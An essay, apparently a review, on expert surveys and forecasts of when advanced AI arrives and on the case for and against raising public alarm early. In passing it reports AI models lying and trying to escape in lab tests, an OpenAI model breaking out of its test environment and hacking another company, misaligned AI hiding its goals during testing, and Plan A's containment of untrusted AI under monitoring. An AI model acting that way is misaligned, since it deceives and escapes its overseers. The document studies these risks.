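AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. The median date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116, but was still many decades later than the date for HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 put full automation of labour 100 years away, which also gives 2116. The match is partly coincidence, because the 2016 figure is a simple median of answers, while the later figures come from fitted curves.

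80,000 Hours suggests that the gap between tasks and occupations may exist because respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines could do all the work better. Respondents may also not have thought carefully about the questions. Another result from the 2023 survey supports this second explanation. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet the survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task, including AI research, by 2027. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* discussed the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

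This contradiction matters for the short forecasts because they depend on AI taking over AI research early. Respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have expected their own job to be one of the last to be automated. They may know something about research that outsiders miss, or they may find it easier to imagine machines doing other people's work.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* handles the inconsistency by treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pooling the answers. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The analysis also recommends reporting a range like this, which shows how little the researchers agree, instead of a single median. Its author is very confident about showing the range but only moderately confident about the pooling, which is fair because pooling two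 incompatible answers does not reveal which of them people meant.

A low response rate adds to the doubt. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, the commenter lilly pointed out that only 15% of those invited had taken part, and that researchers who worry little about AI may not have opened the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the published dates are too early. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias and tested for it, but the tests could not measure the views of people who never replied.

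AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. One of the forecasts soon looked far too late. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

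Müller and Bostrom warned of another weakness in such surveys, that predictions of advanced AI tend to fall "in 25 years or so" whenever they are made. Their own respondents' median was about 28 years away, and the medians for AI researchers in 2023 and LEAP experts in 2026 were both 24 years away. The 2022 survey's median, at 38 years, was an exception. Forecasters may favor about 25 years because it is close enough to be interesting and too distant for anyone to hold them to it. But the milestone has also become harder. The 2012 definition required AI to do most professions as well as a typical person, while LEAP's requires it to beat nearly all professionals in every desk job. Had the definition stayed the same, the predicted wait would probably have shrunk.

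### Metaculus and the economists

Metaculus forecasters give the earliest dates of these large groups. According to 80,000 Hours, in February 2026 they put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020, their median was fifty years away. But over the year to February 2026, both dates moved two years later, around the time the AI Futures Project also pushed back its forecasts.

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and they appear to be unusually interested in AI. Using the same definition of AGI, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030 when they answered in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be because people who study AI learn that AGI is coming soon, or because people who already think so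 choose to study AI.

Economists' reputed scepticism about AI concerns its effects more than its abilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It described three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined.

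These forecasts cover capability only, without allowing for slow adoption, and they are not especially late. One weakness is that respondents could not choose a scenario slower than "slow", which already includes robots that can unload the dishwasher in some homes. LEAP used the same three scenarios, and critics argued that calling so much progress "slow" might lead its respondents to expect more progress. One of LEAP's researchers replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match.

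The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. Even if the rapid scenario came true, economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. They cited as reasons the time firms take to adopt new technology, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the way earlier technologies spread. If transformative AI means a tenfold acceleration in growth, these economists think that even AI that outperformed people at most tasks by 2030 would not have transformed the economy by 2050.

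Other economists consider this far too low. Some growth models predict that output will grow faster and faster if machines can both produce goods and do research. Erdil and Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, not when such AI would arrive. Economists' modest growth forecasts are therefore not evidence that superhuman AI is far away.

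### From AI research to everything else

Surveys show that many informed people expect later dates, but they don't show whether those people are right. Karthik Tadepalli has made one of the fullest arguments for later dates since METR's report on Anthropic. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed position within weeks, partly because the AI Futures Project was using those findings to forecast superhuman AI in 2027.

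The AI Futures Project treats TED-AI as one more milestone on the path to a superhuman researcher. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines have always disputed this step. AI research produces plenty of data and quick feedback, since researchers can soon see whether a program runs or a test score improves. Management, diplomacy and much of medicine provide less of both. If AI needs data from those fields, faster research inside a company's computers may not supply it. Tadepalli finds this obstacle plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

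But a company with superhuman AI researchers would presumably set them to work on this obstacle, and they might find methods that learn from less data or quicker ways of collecting it. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly, which assumes that they would succeed. The AI Futures Project's forecasters allow for failure, since none of them put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 above 65%.

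Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, offer some evidence on how evenly AI improves across kinds of work. Experienced workers assessed AI's performance more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's catalogue of occupations. AI improved steadily in most fields, rather than jumping ahead in a few while others stood still. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, its success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

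Both sides can use this result. Steady improvement makes an overnight leap seem less likely, but it also suggests that AI's abilities rise together, which weakens the idea that its research ability will advance far ahead of the rest. The improvement is also fast enough that, on recent trends, AI would reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But the standard was "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below that of a top expert, and the tasks exclude anything AI cannot attempt through text.

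### What else could explain the acceleration

Second, Tadepalli questions how much of Anthropic's faster progress AI caused. METR had ruled out the computing power used for training as a major cause, but it did not say that the computing power used for experiments had grown at its usual rate. Tadepalli expects that it grew faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps the researchers no more than before.

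How much this explains depends on the size of the acceleration. If the causes multiply, a factor of 1.24 accounts for about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, METR's main estimate from test scores (ln 1.24 ÷ ln 1.9 ≈ 0.33). It accounts for about half of a 1.5-fold acceleration, the bottom of METR's confidence interval. Tadepalli's conclusion that experimental computing power matters about as much as AI's help therefore holds only if the acceleration was smaller than METR's main estimate or computing power more than doubled. But even a third would be hard to reconcile with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

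METR had access to internal evidence that Tadepalli did not, so it may have had good reason to give experiments less weight. Defenders of short timelines can also accept much of Tadepalli's argument. In it, Anthropic would have bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, so the purchase is part of the feedback loop. But a company cannot keep doubling its computing power relative to trend as easily as it can copy software. The more the acceleration depends on hardware, the sooner money, chips and electricity will limit it.

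The third argument is about staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The figure of 12 times at Anthropic came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, which staff answered with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both used the figure to show that AI's help *could* account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli, who had used a more cautious speed-up of 7 times, later calculated that if every researcher really worked even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models.

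The 98% makes sense because a team gains much less from extra people than from working faster. The figures fit a rule in which progress rises with the square root of the number of people. Under that rule, working 7 times as fast has the same effect as having 7² = 49 times as many people, so a company could keep one researcher in 49, or about 2%, and still progress at the same rate.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, being willing to lose 40% of the staff corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, though the true effect was probably somewhat larger.

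This is a good test because people readily claim a large multiple but hesitate to say they would dismiss nearly all their colleagues. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also worked at a different company. The results cast doubt on the 12 times figure, but they don't show that the right number for Anthropic is 1.3.

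### Google DeepMind's pace

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, an October 2026 article from the news site Decrypt. This suggests that AI research is not accelerating everywhere. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

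Tadepalli also sees DeepMind's progress as evidence that AI's help with research may not yet decide which company leads. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had thought DeepMind was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, whose stronger internal models were expected to keep them ahead. But by November DeepMind's newest Gemini models were performing very well on public tests, even though the company had shown the least sign of acceleration.

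Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, soon gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements can be true. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely to promote a product. People with short timelines can take the remark as a sign that DeepMind is joining the trend late. They can add that no one can tell from public tests how far ahead the other companies' unreleased models are, as Tadepalli concedes.

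Both companies have an interest in what they report. Anthropic had told investors that its progress might soon accelerate dramatically, but any AI company that reports a speed-up in a safety document invites calls for stricter precautions. METR's outside review gives some support to Anthropic's claim, while DeepMind's has had no such review. Until it does, forecasters should still treat DeepMind's steady index as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's experience holds for the whole industry.

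### Will faster research feed on itself?

Forecasters who accept that AI speeds up research may still doubt that this will lead to runaway progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The forecasts rose to 18% (presumably the superforecasters', since the experts' were already higher) on the assumption that AI had surpassed human researchers at month-long projects. So these forecasters thought that even if AI came close to being a superhuman researcher, such an acceleration would probably not follow.

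According to the report, researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and wait a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. More or cleverer workers do not necessarily shorten the wait. AI researchers also used to be sceptical about a runaway "intelligence explosion". In the 2016 survey, half of them considered the argument for one unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% considered it likely. By 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, respondents thought there was about a 50% chance of such an explosion once machines could do every task.

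METR's finding partly addresses this doubt, since a doubling at one company is already a large step toward the threefold acceleration in the pilot study, but it does not show that the pace will keep rising. The safety report also accepts that the pace could keep rising, and warns that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance makes the next one easier.

### What the panels had not seen

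Almost all of these surveys are older than METR's report. LEAP's eighth wave closed in May 2026, six months before the report, and the Metaculus figure dates from February. The newest AI Impacts answers were nearly two years old when the report came out. If the autumn's evidence is as strong as the AI Futures Project believes, the same forecasters would now give earlier dates. Some people have already moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

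Large groups may change their views less. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, LEAP asked the same people how much AI would affect society by 2040. Experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Tadepalli thinks the danger in November was in the other direction, and calls people's reactions to the news "suspiciously asymmetric".

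Even before METR reported, people inside an AI company expected much more from AI than people outside it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff use stronger tools and see new models first. They also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be powerful, and much of their work is programming, which is the kind of work AI does best.

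Epoch AI, a research group, found that results from the next year or so may not show which forecasts of HLMI are right. It compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with what happened, and people who expected HLMI by 2030 had been about as accurate as people who expected it later. Both groups can agree on next year's test scores and still predict HLMI decades apart, because they disagree about how much of the world's work those scores represent.

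## The case for raising public alarm early

Raising public alarm early may be useful even if AI that surpasses human experts is 25 years away, because people may need most of that time to prepare for it. People who want to raise the alarm now disagree about whether the goal should be to start preparing sooner, to delay the AI, or both.

### When to start preparing

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell responded to fellow AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution takes to prepare, as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would begin an emergency project at once rather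 than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how long the work would take.

The rule amounts to a subtraction:

latest safe start = date of arrival − time needed to prepare

Suppose safeguards take 20 years to develop. If AGI arrives in 2050, the LEAP experts' median date, work can begin as late as 2030. If it arrives in 2039, their lower quartile, work should have begun in 2019. But if safeguards take only five years, even the earlier date allows a start in 2034. The argument therefore depends on how long safeguards take to develop, which nobody knows. Russell treats this uncertainty as a reason to start early, which is sensible as long as early work requires few resources and remains useful.

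An asteroid is easier to prepare for than AI in one respect, because astronomers could calculate its path and agree on it, and engineers would know what they had to deflect. AI researchers who start decades ahead might prepare for the wrong kind of system. Russell's proposal partly avoids this problem because it concerns the foundations of the field. He wants researchers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, since people cannot specify one completely and correctly. His article argues for a head start on this work and does not call for slower AI development. It mainly addresses AI researchers, who could begin the work without public alarm.

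### Why waiting for a clear signal may fail

Someone could accept Russell's rule and still prefer to wait for a sign that superhuman AI is close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2017 that there would be no sign that everyone accepted. He compared the situation to a building without a fire alarm.

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did so when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so each saw only calm faces.

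Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. AI progress produces warning signs but no such shared signal. When a machine first does something impressive, such as beating the world chess champion in 1997, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Most researchers cannot judge from their own work how close the leading team is, and even the leading team may not know. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

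Yudkowsky therefore expected no agreed sign of AGI ten, five or even two years before it arrived. He suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, the obstacle was fear of looking foolish, and more evidence about timing will not remove that fear.

The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic fits this prediction, since informed readers still disagreed about whether superhuman AI was a year away or much further. However, governments often act without general agreement, so some may still act in time without an agreed signal. The smoke experiment also suggests a reason to alarm the public rather than only a few specialists. If people stay seated because everyone around them looks calm, visibly worried people could make it easier for others to respond.

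In 2017 Yudkowsky wanted a head start for alignment research, but his institute, MIRI, now mainly wants delay. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a halt, possibly lasting decades, to all work that advances the frontier of general AI.

### Buying time

The "buying time" essay by Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez, published in November 2022, was an early argument for putting delay ahead of research. The three had previously encouraged nearly every technically skilled person they met to work on alignment. They changed their minds because a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year, including the best ones. They thought it plausible that the best were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher, so a median researcher might achieve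 more by giving the best ones more time than by joining them.

They estimated that 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and wanted to cut this to about 50%. The delay needed to make up for this shift depends heavily on how much researchers differ in productivity. Suppose that 80 people are working on alignment, AGI is ten years away, and 30 of them leave to buy time. If all 80 are equally productive, the remaining 50 need 16 years to do the same work, so those who left must delay AGI by six years to break even. Now suppose that four of the 80 each achieve as much as 50 ordinary researchers, and all four stay. The departures then reduce research output by only 11%, and a delay of about 15 months is enough to make up for the loss.

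Larsen and colleagues roughly calculated that an hour spent buying time would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research, though they were already revising the estimate. A reader called Linch was unconvinced and, in a comment on Akash's repost of the essay, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people making AI more capable. On those numbers, buying time looked about a hundred times less efficient.

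An average member of a group of 300 researchers does one three-hundredth of its work. To make up for leaving to campaign for a delay, that person needs to delay AGI by only one three-hundredth of a year, or a little over a day, for each year of effort. But if progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, persuading one of 30,000 developers to stop for a year delays AGI by only about 18 minutes, so the campaigner would have to persuade about a hundred of them. Buying time is therefore a good use of an average researcher's career only if it changes something larger than individual careers, such as a company's policy or a law.

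The same three authors listed activities in a second essay, *Ways to buy time*:

| Activity | How it might buy time |
|---|---|
| Talking directly to AI researchers | Some have not heard the arguments about extinction, and others have doubts that a conversation could address |
| Writing more concrete accounts of the danger | Many researchers want evidence from experiments rather than philosophy |
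| Demonstrating deception or other dangerous behaviour in AI models | A company might hold back a model after seeing what it can do |
| Finding flaws in alignment proposals | Researchers who expect an existing method to work see little reason to slow down |
| Bringing safety researchers and AI developers together | Companies that trust each other may feel less need to race |
| Supporting safety and governance teams inside companies | These teams can argue for slower research and tighter security |
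| Promoting common safety standards | Companies could publish less about new methods, or agree to help a rival close to AGI instead of racing it |

The authors considered direct conversations, demonstrations and joint events the most important. Almost everything on their list is aimed at the few thousand people who build AI or study its safety, and they admitted having less experience with government. They did not propose a campaign to frighten the public, and their argument supports one only if public pressure changes what companies do.

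Larsen and colleagues wanted to raise alarm mainly to slow AI development, and saw more safety research as a further benefit. They thought OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, which gave the leaders some room to slow down. They also warned that careless outreach could do harm, for example by making AI developers lose respect for safety researchers or by leaving people confused about the danger.

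### Whether restraint is realistic

Many people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. Katja Grace disputed this in the December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* for AI Impacts. Grace did not firmly recommend a slowdown, but thought the starting assumption should be that some slowing was probably worthwhile. Grace also accused AI safety researchers of a double standard, because they willingly took on the enormous problem of designing a safe superintelligence but gave up on slowing AI as soon as it looked difficult.

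Grace lists valuable technologies that people have restrained over safety or ethical concerns, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some of this caution was probably excessive, but it shows that economic value does not always decide what people build. Few of these technologies attracted as much investment as AI, however, so they may have been easier to restrain.

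Restraint does not always need a treaty. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, and that this requires no agreement because nobody wants to. If people came to see dangerous AI the same way, they could avoid it without much central coordination. Public alarm would help, since Grace expects broad condemnation of AI progress to influence which jobs people take, what companies allow and what legislatures pass. The suggested methods include vivid demonstrations, science fiction, television appearances and opinion articles. The aim is to delay AI progress, including by halting particular kinds of work until researchers can show that the work is safe.

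The usual reply is that a country that slows down will lose an arms race. Grace answers with a simple game. Two countries each choose whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. The average results for the first country are:

| | Second country builds | Second country holds back |
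|---|---|---|
| First country builds | −6 | −1 |
| First country holds back | −10 | 0 |

In an ordinary arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other side does. In this game, each country does best by copying the other. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the first country's results are:

- building alone: 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 if both hold back
- building when the other builds: −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back

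Below a 45% chance of disaster, each country should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, it should copy the other, and above 90% it should never build. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds are not real-world estimates. Losing everything would presumably be far more than 10 times as bad as the expense of building AI. That would lower the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because a country that holds back while the other builds suffers the same disaster. Each country acts on its own estimate of the chance of disaster, so alarm among leaders could turn a race into a situation where both sides would rather wait, even if the technology stayed the same.

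The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion. In one of his examples, humanity faces a 50% chance of extinction if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country then has reason to rush only if it expects the other to, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith adds that one powerful government or company that considers the danger imaginary could still prevent mutual restraint, because it would rush whatever the others did.

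Carlsmith's main reason for restraint is that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. The research cannot help developers who move to the next stage before they know how to make it safe. He therefore wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", so that they can slow AI development if stronger evidence shows they need to. He calls the need for widespread political will the first and most central obstacle, and supports efforts to tell people around the world how urgent the danger is.

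Using alarm this way combines a head start with a delay, since people must develop ways to slow AI development before they can use them. Carlsmith does not want safety researchers to abandon technical work for campaigning. He also prefers repeated checks, with clear standards for moving to the next stage, to a single long pause. He accepts that delay has drawbacks and that some international agreements could concentrate power dangerously. But he thinks critics who admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive should say what they would do in that case.

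### What Plan A would do with ten years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of how people could use a delay. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

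AI development continues under the agreement. The two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI ability in step. In the mid-2030s they pause at top-expert-dominating AI and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, describes how the work would proceed:

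1. Staff keep the AI systems in secure data centres, where AI from other companies and countries watches everything they do. Safety depends on containment at this stage because nobody knows whether the systems are trustworthy.
2. Researchers use them to develop AI that will do honest alignment research instead of faking it.
3. The more trustworthy systems work on the alignment of superintelligence. Ideally, they replace today's methods with a kind of AI whose safety people can prove mathematically.
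4. Meanwhile, people debate what values the AI should have and whose instructions it should follow.

If the problem remains unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue. Plan A is mainly a plan for delay, and most of the research happens near the end, when AI can do much of it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says a few months would probably be too short. A clever AI with the wrong goals might hide them during testing, so developers could not simply find and fix each fault. They might also have to restart training several times as methods changed. He doubts that human researchers could solve the problem without AI even in a decade.

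A longer delay would bring its own dangers. Alexander notes that arms control agreements tend to collapse, and that as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will need less hardware and become easier to hide. Under the plan, inspectors are also expected to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. By the plan's calculations, a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

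The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo considers it the least bad plan he knows of, but puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

Timing may be a more immediate problem. Kokotajlo discusses a president who makes the decision in 2028 or 2029, but by November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Alexander says the equipment for inspecting data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Russell's rule therefore applies to delay as well as to safety research. To have the option of an agreement in 2028, governments need to start developing the equipment by 2026 or 2027, possibly before most voters or politicians want a slowdown.

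Alexander makes the same point about policy. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at that point decides what happens. Early alarm would lead people to prepare a plan before a crisis creates the political will to adopt it.

### Incidents and the theory of warning shots

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against waiting for a frightening event before campaigning. Waiting would make sense if such events could be relied on to convince governments that AI is getting out of control. They do convince the American government in Plan A, where the crisis comes from several "Mythos moments", surprising advances named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

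Yudkowsky and Soares expect most warnings to be unclear. AI models have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, but each time people could say the test was contrived or the model was playing a role. A clear disaster might not help much either. They think a superintelligence would leave no time to respond, so any disaster that people survive will come from weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could reply that the real danger was misuse and that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

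They also doubt that shocks lead governments to act wisely. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The possibility alone might have led countries to ban the riskiest research on viruses, but most of that research continued. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The Iraq example supports the case for preparation, although the prepared group chose the wrong target.

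Shocks can restrain a technology for decades. Russell notes that the world added nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. But nuclear power already had organised opponents before Chernobyl, and everyone could see that a reactor had caused the disaster.

An AI disaster could be much harder to recognise. Campaigners for a pause give the example of an AI system that controls hospital equipment and decides to let intensive-care patients die. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest. The campaigners conclude that an incident works as a warning only if people have already decided that such an event would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. In their view, an incident's effect therefore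 depends on years of public education beforehand.

Researchers who support a halt to frontier AI development have published a more detailed list of eight conditions for a successful warning shot. They applied most of them to a pandemic that someone created with AI's help:

| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible |
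| Timely | It leaves enough time to respond | Doubtful, since it could overwhelm governments while AI development continued |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People do not get used to it gradually | Yes |
| Unexpected | It makes people reconsider their beliefs | Yes |
| Attribution | People blame AI | Doubtful, since even the origin of COVID-19 is disputed |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, since AI would probably help with the response |
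| Response available | Advocates have a suitable policy ready | Not assessed, because it depends on preparation rather than the event |

The researchers found similar weaknesses in military and cyber incidents, and concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. Past cyberattacks suggest that public alarm depends more on disruption to daily life than on technical seriousness. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it caused shortages and panic buying. Attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

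These two accounts are in some tension, because an incident has to surprise people but also fit what they have learned about AI. Too many warnings could make an incident unsurprising, and too few could leave people unable to interpret it. An incident can meet both requirements if people know which abilities would be dangerous but do not expect them so soon. Some of the people most alarmed by ChatGPT had thought carefully about what fluent machine language would imply, but had assumed it was far away.

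The term "warning shot" is open to objection because it is a judgment about an incident rather than a fact about it. Several of the eight conditions, including attribution and backlash, describe how people react. When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, 80,000 Hours presented this as real-world loss of control, but a security engineer might see only a fault to repair. Calling the incident a warning shot means taking a position on what more capable AI will do. The theory is also hard to disprove, because any incident that leads to action counts as a warning shot, and the lack of action after any other incident can be explained by saying the public was not ready.

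Yudkowsky, Soares and the pause campaigners argue that raising alarm early helps the public understand AI before an incident occurs, so that the incident can lead to a delay. This argument might justify preparing policies and building relationships with officials even if most voters are not yet interested. Campaigners also have reason to be careful about which incidents they call warnings, because people who suspect them of raising false alarms may ignore the next warning.

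## The case that early alarm fails or backfires

Some of the strongest objections to raising alarm early come from people who think AI could be catastrophic. They worry that early warnings could use up the public's trust, provoke the wrong laws or make AI a partisan issue.

### Lost credibility

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine drew ridicule for claiming that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares named a pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the online supplement to their book. On their account, the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each concern about AI, and does so too early. Everyone else rightly dismisses the concern because the technology is still weak, but they learn not to take it seriously and keep dismissing it as the technology improves.

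Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already happened with machine consciousness. In science fiction, people reconsider how they treat a machine when it claims to have feelings. Real chatbots, trained to imitate people, made such claims when they probably had no feelings, and companies responded by changing what the models say. Under OpenAI's April 2025 guidelines, for example, ChatGPT was not supposed to raise the subject unprompted. Researchers have similarly grown used to small, clumsy cases of AI deceiving people or trying to escape.

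Yudkowsky and Soares take this pattern as another reason not to wait for an unmistakable warning. Someone else could accept it and conclude that campaigners should save their credibility for later. But Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the pattern by applying it to all alarms about AI, when it best fits claims about existing systems. LaMDA's limitations counted against Lemoine's claim because the claim was about LaMDA, but the weakness of today's AI does not refute a warning about future AI unless it gave a date that has passed.

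In 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The main concern among some people who shared their fears was that the warning might have succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was still 20 or 30 years away, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some everyday harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look foolish and be hard to persuade again when the danger became acute. Campaigners could reduce this risk by saying that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might be decades away.

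Others replied that AI would keep impressing people, so the warnings would look early rather than silly. This has held up well so far, since by late 2026 few people could say the excitement of 2023 had come to nothing. But people can be impressed by a technology without fearing it, and someone who uses AI every day without harm may become more comfortable with it each year.

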